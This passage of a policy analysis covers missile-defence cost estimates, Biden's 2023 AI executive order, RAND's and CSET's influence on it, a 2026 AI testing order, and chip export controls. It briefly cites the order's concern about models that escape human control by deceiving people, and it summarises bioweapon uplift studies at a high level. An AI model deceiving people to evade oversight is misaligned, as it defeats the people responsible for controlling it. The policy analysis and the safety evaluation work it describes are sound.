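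CBO's May 2026 estimate, quoted at length in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, used a more detailed model and reached similar numbers. To fire two shots at each of ten missiles launched together, the United States would need 20 interceptors in range. CBO calculated that this takes a fleet of 7,800, because only one in 390 would be in range. The same fleet could engage ten more missiles launched later or from a distant country, since other interceptors would be in range. But if an enemy fired 20 missiles at once from one area, about half would get past this layer.

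### The price

CBO estimated that a system matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, in 2026 dollars. The space interceptors account for 60 per cent of that. Each satellite would cost $22 million on average, and drag from the upper atmosphere would bring it down after about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would therefore take about 30,000 satellites and cost $743 billion, including operations. The ground-based interceptors, sensors and other parts would cost $448 billion, but without the space interceptors the system would not match Trump's order.

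The administration's figures are much lower than CBO's estimate of $1.2 trillion. In May 2025 Trump said Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, has since raised the figure to $185 billion over ten years. At CBO's price, the first 7,800 satellites alone would cost about $172 billion.

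CBO found that launches would make up less than 5 per cent of the cost of the space layer, assuming a launch price of $500 per kilogram, well below today's. Building the satellites is the main expense, which weakens supporters' frequent argument that cheap rockets have changed the economics. Lair and colleagues still consider launches a limiting factor, but mainly because they priced each interceptor at only $1.3 million, a figure they called unlikely and chose to be generous to the defence. Their total for the Hami silos was about $118 billion before replacements, and it would be about $600 billion at CBO's price per satellite.

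The FPRI report also mistakenly gives the cost of a doubled fleet against the Russian missiles as about $4 billion, while its own table implies about $23 billion. The error makes the defence look cheaper, so it does not help the argument against space interceptors.

### Think tanks for and against

The most persistent critic at a think tank is Todd Harrison of AEI, a conservative institute that might have been expected to side with a Republican president. In September 2025, eight months before CBO published its figure, he estimated that about $1 trillion over two decades would buy space-based interceptors able to stop five missiles in the boost phase, along with a large number of other defences. After CBO's estimate came out, he told Defense One that "SBIs [space-based interceptors] do not scale" (*Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds*). Harrison objects even to building prototypes,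 because a successful test would show that one interceptor works but would not change the number needed. He would spend the money on ground-based interceptors and defences against drones.

Lair and colleagues oppose space interceptors mainly because of how rivals would respond. China and Russia could fire cheap unarmed rockets to use up the interceptors, or attack the satellites with missiles and lasers. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory where Teller had worked, found that small anti-satellite weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Brilliant Pebbles. Modern anti-satellite missiles probably cost much more than those in the study, so the advantage may be smaller today.

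Think tanks that support Golden Dome tend to support its aim more than its space interceptors. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* argues that the United States needs better protection because its 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California could not handle even a moderately large attack. The council takes money from Pentagon contractors, yet its article expresses doubt that the country could protect thousands of satellites that pass predictably over its rivals, and says a new system will almost certainly not be working by 2028.

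The most optimistic recent figure came from a contractor, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which in 2025 proposed 2,000 satellites for about $25 billion, each weighing 40 to 80 kilograms. The physicist David Wright concluded that these satellites were far too light. Using his method, Lair and colleagues calculated that a satellite with a four-kilometre-per-second interceptor would weigh about 715 kilograms.

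### The programme's reply

Guetlein told members of Congress in April 2026 that outside analysts are "not estimating what I'm building". In his view, they multiply the cost of older systems. He is right that CBO did not price his actual plan, as CBO acknowledged. David Mosher, its director of national security analysis, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* that "nobody knows what they're building yet". But the complaint about older systems can't apply to the largest item, interceptors in orbit, because there are no older ones to copy.

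The Pentagon has also made the reply hard to check. Mosher said in August that it had refused CBO's requests for briefings. Harrison thinks the two figures differ because the administration is not building what the order describes. CBO offered the same explanation and added that other parts of the defence budget may pay for some of the work.

Guetlein has since given Harrison's explanation some support. In April he told Congress that the boost-phase interceptors would not go into production if they proved unaffordable. In September he said the priority was to stop "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", meaning a surprise strike on American leaders or an attack by a country such as North Korea. That goal is much smaller than the one the order set. He stated it four months after CBO's report, but nothing public shows that the report caused the change, since he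 had kept his plans secret until then. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing defences, and the second, due in 2035, will depend on new technology.

Work on space interceptors continues. Twelve companies have passed ground tests in a competition with $3.2 billion in prizes, and the first flight tests are due in 2027.

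Money is now the more immediate problem. In 2025 Congress gave missile defence $24 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. For 2027 the administration asked for about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome, all but $400 million of it through reconciliation. In August Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made the funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). Senate Republican leader John Thune indicated in September that a second reconciliation payment was unlikely.

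In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut the request sharply in a draft bill, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. The committee said that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success, an objection to how the programme is funded rather than to whether the interceptors can work. The government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds spending at the previous year's level, and the White House has asked Congress to allow $5 billion more for Golden Dome under it. The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, told reporters that work was continuing on money already committed from the 2025 law, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

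## How catastrophic AI risk entered an executive order

In 2023 the claim that AI might soon help someone kill millions of people reached the White House, although nobody could check it with arithmetic, the way reviewers could check the case for missile defence. On October 30 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the government on their most powerful AI models and the results of their safety tests.

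Much of the order dealt with privacy, jobs and civil rights, but one part treated AI as a catastrophic risk that could cause mass deaths or lead to people losing control of the technology. Framing the issue this way settles which problem officials should solve and who should solve it. Researchers at RAND and elsewhere, often funded by the same foundation, had urged Washington to adopt this framing.

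### What section 4 required

Section 4 of the executive order (Federal Register, 2023) covers catastrophic risk and deals mainly with "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose AI models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order gives three examples of what such a model might do: make it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or escape human control by deceiving people.

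Officials had no reliable way to measure those abilities in 2023, so the drafters used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the reporting rules applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ in about twelve days.

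Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Developers had to report their training plans, their security, and who held each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, companies had to report only the tests they had already run on biological weapons, hacking, influence over events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order gave officials no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

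The order included separate instructions on biology. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and the Pentagon had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. The White House science office had to write standards for how companies that make DNA to order should check both the sequences and the customers. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the standards.

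### Testing Cruz's claim about RAND

On September 19, 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations for what the government should do about advanced AI (Alstott, 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). A year later, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, on behalf of the Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) that the order "captures all six".

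| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 contained | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with over 10,000 advanced chips should report them, secure them, and check who runs very large computations | Owners report large clusters. Commerce proposes rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Large part |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must protect them from theft and leaks | Developers above 10²⁶ operations must report their protections, but need not adopt any | Same threshold, weaker duty |
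| Independent assessors review models before, during and after training, and can have unsafe ones held back | Developers report their own test results | Weak |
| A legal safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | Nothing equivalent | None |
| Gene synthesis companies and makers of synthesis machines must know their customers | Standards for screening customers, enforced through federal research grants | Part |
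| Companies must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Standards for screening sequences, enforced the same way, with no set length | Part |

Cruz's claim is wrong as he stated it. Section 4 dealt with five of Alstott's six subjects but adopted none of his recommendations in full. The closest provision to the safe harbour was an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure. Alstott's most demanding recommendation was independent assessment, which he had compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The order reduced it to a requirement to submit paperwork.

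Alstott was not the first to suggest the figure of 10²⁶, though it looks like better evidence of his influence than the shared subjects. A paper on regulating frontier AI by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from AI companies, universities and policy institutes had used it as an example in July 2023. That month the White House also announced voluntary promises by leading AI companies to test their models for biological, hacking and self-copying abilities. The drafters could have found both the figure and the subjects without reading Alstott's testimony.

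Days before the order came out, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that its analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Cruz's letter cites a December 2023 Politico report that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. In both accounts RAND contributed to the text, but they differ on how much it wrote. Few think tanks have left such clear evidence of contributing to an official document, though nobody outside can tell which sentences came from RAND without seeing the drafts.

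Biden's order also left out licensing for advanced AI, which RAND's staff had wanted more. In April 2023 Alstott circulated a detailed licensing plan, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He told recipients that it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND later explained that the plan was unfinished.

### Matheny, Alstott and the Horizon fellows

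Matheny was the founding director of CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that opened in 2019. He held senior White House posts on technology and national security from March 2021 to June 2022 and then went to RAND. Alstott worked in the White House during the same period and also moved to RAND.

While in government, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET on a temporary IPA assignment. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan helped design export controls on advanced chips to China and was the White House's special adviser on AI when Biden signed the order. He told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff.

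RAND's advice on the order came from two people who had recently worked in the White House, and it went to an office that included a former colleague of Matheny's. These connections help explain how RAND got its drafts considered, and they fit the pattern Little found in earlier presidencies.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, paid for AI and biosecurity specialists to work in government. In October 2023, Politico described its reach in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing AI licences. Other current and former fellows were at the Pentagon, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, and think tanks including RAND and CSET.

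Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws that mattered to their funders. Horizon replied that the fellowship was not meant to advance particular policy goals and that it did not screen applicants for their views on AI. A planning document from August 2022 had said the programme would consider people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed ideological diversity. Some fellows have since published essays that argue against framing AI as a catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner later counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

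None of this shows that Horizon shaped the executive order. Most of the fellows critics named worked in Congress, which did not write the order or pass Blumenthal's licensing plan. The fellows may have made senators more familiar with the subject, but the people known to have worked on section 4 were at RAND.

### The foundation behind the institutes

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded much of this network. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money and ranks the risks of advanced AI among the world's largest problems.

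| Recipient | Sum | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch | Start-up funding |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 | Further support |
| Horizon | About $3 million | 2022 | First group of fellows |
| RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million | May 2023 | Biosecurity |

Politico reported most of these sums. Good Ventures, another organisation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon a further $11.8 million in 2023. CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy in its early years. The foundation's two grants to RAND came to only about 5 per cent of what the US government paid RAND in a typical year, but Matheny could spend them as he chose.

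RAND said that no funder influences its findings and that the grants had no bearing on its AI advice. The dates partly support this. Alstott was already circulating a detailed licensing plan in the month of the first grant, so he probably did not get his views from the money. Matheny had worked on AI and security at CSET and in the White House. Open Philanthropy probably chose people who agreed with it and then helped them do more, as Andrew Marshall had done when he paid analysts to develop the idea of a revolution in military affairs.

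Moskovitz also had a financial stake in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, having joined a $124 million investment in the new AI company in 2021. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In September 2023, while RAND was advising the White House, Matheny became one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. RAND called him a "financially disinterested trustee". He stepped down that December.

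Moskovitz promised to give any return on his investment to philanthropy. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

### Two opposite complaints

Cruz thought that the order protected "powerful and established AI companies" and that RAND had helped because of its ties to them. In his letter, he called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also described Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic nine months after Matheny had left that role, and he presented section 4 as a plan to control speech. The closest provisions concern detecting and labelling AI-generated images and text, and their binding part would have covered only the government's own material.

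His argument about favouritism is more serious, because licences can protect existing firms. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests that newcomers may not be able to pay for. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made the same objection from the left. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that rules for the most powerful models impose costs on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but not on smaller ones.

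Levine's answer applies better to the order than to licensing. A start-up that trained models with less than 10²⁶ operations did not have to file reports, and no company needed permission for anything. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had also publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition does not fit well with the idea that the foundation pushed for licences to enrich Anthropic.

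Raji's larger complaint was that attention to extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress would give the subject one burst of attention and then move on. RAND replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time.

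Biden's executive order covered both catastrophic risk and present harms, with whole sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy. But most of the new duties for AI developers and cloud companies were in section 4, on safety and security. On present harms, Biden mainly told agencies to study problems, write guidance and use existing laws. Catastrophic risk got the firmer rules, but it did not push everything else out of the order, so any critics who expected that were wrong.

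### What the evidence showed

Alstott told the Senate that AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics. He cited no study, only earlier testimony by Matheny. Senator Mitt Romney said Alstott's testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

At the time, RAND was testing whether language models could help people plan a biological attack. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest gave small teams seven weeks to plan one. Some teams had only the internet, while others could also use one of two language models. Experts scored how workable the plans were. An interim report in October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the order, said that the models had not given explicit instructions for making a weapon but had offered guidance that could help with planning. The final report, in January 2024, found no statistically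 significant difference between plans made with and without a language model.

The study involved too few teams to detect a modest effect, and Alstott was mostly warning about future models, but RAND's results did not support his testimony about the present. A larger OpenAI experiment that month gave 50 biology experts and 50 students tasks related to making a biological threat. With access to GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant.

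Later models did better. In a trial Anthropic reported in May 2025, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using only the internet scored about 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored about 63 per cent. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon.

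Someone can have a good plan and still lack the skill to carry it out in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices practical tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. About 5 per cent of those who could use AI completed the core steps, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though the differences could have been due to chance. AI has improved a great deal since then, so current models may help novices more than these results suggest.

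Measurements since 2023 have moved in the direction Alstott predicted, at least for knowledge and planning, so the forecast looks better supported today than it did then. But no public experiment has confirmed the claim's most important step, in which an untrained person makes a working pathogen.

### The revocation, and what outlasted it

Donald Trump had promised to repeal the order and did so within hours of returning to office on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it.

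Some of the ideas outlasted the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in 2024 to give a government institute access to major new models before and after release. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still tests models that companies volunteer. California used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a 2025 law on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Trump's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. This resembles two of Alstott's least expensive recommendations.

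### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find serious security flaws in software on its own. The company limited access to the government and to selected firms whose software supports much of the internet and other critical systems. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn 2026) reports that OpenAI soon had a model almost as capable, GPT-5.5, according to tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. These results gave some independent support to Anthropic's claims, which was important because the company had an interest in making its product sound powerful.

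Bullock (2026) recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trump's officials had spent months dismissing warnings about AI and national security. They then spent weeks negotiating an executive order on testing. The draft invited companies to submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support for it.

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, but he called off the ceremony that day, when executives were already travelling to it. He told reporters "I didn't like certain aspects of it" and said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had phoned him to object, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced AI. Sacks had reportedly said earlier that week that he would not oppose the plan,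 but he now argued that voluntary testing would work as a licence in practice and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory.

Trump signed a revised version on June 2. It cut the 90 days to 30, and Sacks dropped his opposition, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also says it must not be read as creating a compulsory licence. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) concluded that the core of the draft had survived, including secret government testing.

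| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that triggered scrutiny of models | Mass-casualty weapons, hacking, loss of human control | Hacking |
| Models covered | At first, those above 10²⁶ operations | Those above a level of hacking ability that the National Security Agency (NSA) decides |
| What companies do | File compulsory reports | Choose whether to give access, for up to 30 days before sharing a model with selected partners |
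| Who tests | Mostly the companies | Government agencies, in secret |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that gaps would open if major developers declined to take part. Within ten days of the signing, the government showed that it did not need their consent when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers on June 12 to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign users from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the version meant for the public. Anthropic temporarily withdrew public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved a wider release in July.

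The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called Biden's rules small by comparison. Although the centre is a Democratic-leaning critic of the president, its conclusion is close to what Sacks had predicted. He had expected the pressure to come through the testing scheme, but it came through export controls, a power the order did not create.

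The White House completed the testing framework in August and kept it secret. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it does not restrict open models, which anyone can download, once they are released. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Because it is unpublished, outsiders cannot compare it with think tank papers, as the Senate testimony lets them do with Biden's order.

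### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have responded to the same events with three proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The July version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

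Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

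In 2023, Alstott asked for outside assessment at each stage of development and a way to hold back unsafe models. These bills come much closer to that than Biden's order did. The similarity doesn't prove that the drafters used his testimony, since many people had proposed something similar by then. It does fit Kingdon's account of policy windows, with Mythos as the new problem that made politicians want an old proposal.

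### Did the demonstration matter more than the forecast?

The forecast of biological attacks and Mythos differed most clearly in whom they persuaded. The forecast reached an administration whose staff included people from CSET, and the next president cancelled the resulting executive order on his first day. In about eight weeks, Mythos changed the behaviour of that president's administration, even though he had campaigned on cancelling the order. Most of the later argument was about how long the tests should last and which agency should run them.

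The demonstration also led to a narrower policy. Trump's order names hacking because that is what Mythos did, and it leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. A year before Mythos, Anthropic had reported large gains in biological planning from a trial, but that led to no comparable order. Volunteers in the trial had written hypothetical plans, whereas Mythos found flaws in software that banks and government departments were using. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led much of the response. Officials seem to have cared less about how well a danger had been measured than about whether it was already present in systems they were responsible for.

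Other explanations are possible. Anthropic restricted the model before any official asked it to, which made the warning more believable and gave the government a precedent that was easy to follow. The company was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. The Brennan Center notes that the June restrictions raised suspicions of retaliation, which the administration's allies deny. Public opinion had also shifted. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79 per cent of Republican voters supported government testing before release.

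Although the danger had been demonstrated, no published test showed that 30 days was enough to examine a model or that 90 was too many. The 30-day period followed phone calls from Sacks and two men with their own AI companies, and the agencies then had to design their tests to fit it.

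## How the AI race with China became official policy

When Trump called off the signing of his AI order in May 2026, he said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Biden's officials had used similar language in 2022 to justify cutting China off from advanced chips. Both administrations accepted a claim that had spread through Washington in the late 2010s, that leadership in AI will decide which countries are powerful and that China may take it from the United States.

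The claim combines three predictions. If the country with the best AI gains wealth and military strength from it, productivity should eventually grow faster there, and the difference should show in military exercises. If the leader can keep its advantage, rivals should need years rather than months to match each new model. If China can overtake the United States, the gap between the two countries' chips and models should be shrinking. Only the last prediction is easy to check now, because anyone can download and test the leading Chinese models, whereas American analysts in 1960 could not count Soviet missiles.

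### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in a 2018 defence law. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. The vice chair, Robert Work, had put AI at the centre of the Third Offset Strategy. Jason Matheny, then the director of CSET, was also a member.

The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2021, warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners thought China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within ten years, and cited its plans, resources and research progress. They had much less evidence that AI would reorder national power, and relied partly on a comparison with electricity.

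The 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the armed forces be "AI-ready" by 2025 and that American chipmaking stay at least two generations ahead of China's. It also recommended doubling spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

Several commissioners worked for companies that could expect to gain. Congress wanted people who understood the industry, and nearly all such people had money or careers in it. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz worked for Microsoft, and Andrew Moore worked for Google's cloud division. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave all four companies a share of a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. The Pentagon had been trying to buy commercial cloud services since 2017, so the commission did not create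 that demand. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman.

Congress adopted some of the commission's proposals before the final report came out, because the commissioners had sent their recommendations in stages. The defence law for 2021 made the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report to the deputy secretary and set up a task force on giving academic researchers access to computing power. The same law included the National AI Initiative Act, which the House Science Committee led, according to its *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). In August 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act provided about $52 billion for semiconductors and a 25 per cent tax credit for building chip factories. The commission had asked for a 40 per cent credit, but senators had already introduced a bill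 for chip subsidies and a tax credit nine months before its final report.

Congress did not create the White House technology council or the academy for government technologists that the commission wanted, and research spending never came near $32 billion. The commission generally did best with proposals that already had sponsors in Congress.

Schmidt then founded a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue the work. At one of its events in September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips, the commission's goal, was no longer enough. America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", he said. Three weeks later the government published its chip rules.

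### CSET's case for controlling chips

CSET had spent three years arguing that chips were the best place to apply pressure. CSET researcher Saif Khan made an early version of the case in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), which focused on the machines that print circuits onto silicon.

The argument starts with transistor size, because chips with smaller transistors do more computing for the money. Khan (2021) estimated in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that a country limited to transistors larger than 16 nanometres would pay five times as much for the same computing as one with 5-nanometre chips, the best then available. A country limited to transistors larger than 45 nanometres would pay 25 times as much.

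Very few companies sell the tools a factory needs to make small transistors. These tools account for up to 80 per cent of the cost of a chip factory, according to *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020). Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90 per cent of the market, and Chinese firms had about 2 per cent. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the smallest features. Khan called such inputs "chokepoints" because China needed them and could not yet get them elsewhere.

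If the three countries refused to sell the tools, China would have to keep importing its best chips. The sellers could then refuse to sell it chips for weapons or surveillance. Khan and Flynn predicted that China's share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent. Weighted by chip quality, its share would fall from 3 to 0.2 per cent.

Khan attached two conditions. No country should impose controls unless every country that made the tools took part, and Chinese companies should be free to keep buying chips for peaceful commercial use. Those companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, against about $15 billion a year in Chinese state subsidies, so a broad ban would hurt the American industry far more than the subsidies did.

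### The rules of October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued the new rules on October 7, 2022. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. The table compares the original rules with Khan's 2021 paper.

| | What Khan advised | What the October 2022 rules did | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
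| Chipmaking tools | Refuse them to Chinese factories below a chosen transistor size, with 16 nanometres as one option | Presumed refusal for Chinese-owned factories making processors at 16 nanometres or below | Close |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Consider exempting them, with conditions | Decided case by case | Close |
| Allies | Act together or not at all | Acted alone. Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 | Opposite at first |
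| Advanced AI chips | Refuse the Chinese state, its military and abusers of human rights, but broadly allow civilian sales | Licence needed for every customer in China, with refusal presumed | Opposite |
| Renting chips through the cloud | Vet large purchases | Not covered | None |

The rules on chipmaking tools are close to what CSET recommended, but the rules on AI chips are not. CSET wanted China to depend on American chips, which requires selling them, while Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, which is a reason not to sell them.

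Several people with CSET connections were in a position to carry the idea into government. Besides Matheny, Khan went to work for the National Security Council, where Tarun Chhabra, another former CSET fellow, ran the technology staff. These connections, the timing and the close match on tools are strong evidence that CSET influenced the tool controls.

The idea also had other sources. CNAS recommended deeper controls on chipmaking equipment with allies. The National Security Commission on AI wanted Japan and the Netherlands to refuse China the same printing machines that CSET had singled out, but Matheny belonged to both the commission and CSET, so its recommendation was not really independent. Trump's first administration is a stronger alternative source. Khan records that the Dutch stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019, after American officials pressed them to. In 2020 the United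 States stopped factories anywhere from using American tools to make chips for Huawei, a Chinese technology company. CSET worked out how to apply this existing policy to China's whole chip industry.

CSET's forecasts can now be partly checked. Khan had warned that broad chip controls could severely and irreparably harm the American industry. Instead, Nvidia's yearly revenue rose from about $27 billion to $130 billion in the two years after the rules because of heavy demand from AI companies outside China. Khan had also said that without EUV machines China could get no further than 7-nanometre chips. A Huawei phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip went on sale in August 2023, and Chinese factories have made slow progress since. CSET expected China to need at least a decade to build a commercial EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had a prototype that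 produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

The government ignored Khan's condition about allies, and China benefited. Chinese factories stocked up on foreign machines, and in 2024 more than a third of ASML's sales were to China. The forecast that China's quality-weighted share would fall to 0.2 per cent cannot be checked against these results, because it assumed stricter and better-coordinated controls.

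### The records on Ben Buchanan

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published the records of Ben Buchanan's IPA assignment, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Buchanan was running CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity when Matheny hired him, and he stayed on Georgetown's payroll at the government's expense. His 2020 CSET paper, *The AI Triad*, described AI as the product of data, algorithms and computing power. Semafor has called him one of the key architects of Biden's chip controls.

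The newspaper presented this as a possible conflict of interest because CSET's main funder had ties to Anthropic, which urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the export controls. Senator Cruz had argued in letters to federal agencies in 2024 that such assignments let AI companies shape policy from the inside.

Buchanan replied that he had worked his entire career to ensure that the United States, not China, leads the world in AI. He said he had taken leave from his professorship and followed the ethics rules. He added that Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. Stanford researchers Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) call this practice "governing by assignment" and describe it as a response to the government's shortage of experts.

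The records show who hired Buchanan and how the government paid for him, but they contain no instruction from CSET or its donor. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Anthropic also had a much smaller interest in the controls in 2022, before it had released a product, than in 2025. There is good evidence that CSET's staff brought its ideas into government, but Khan's move matters more than Buchanan's because Khan had written the detailed plan for chips.

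### The diffusion rule and the controls today

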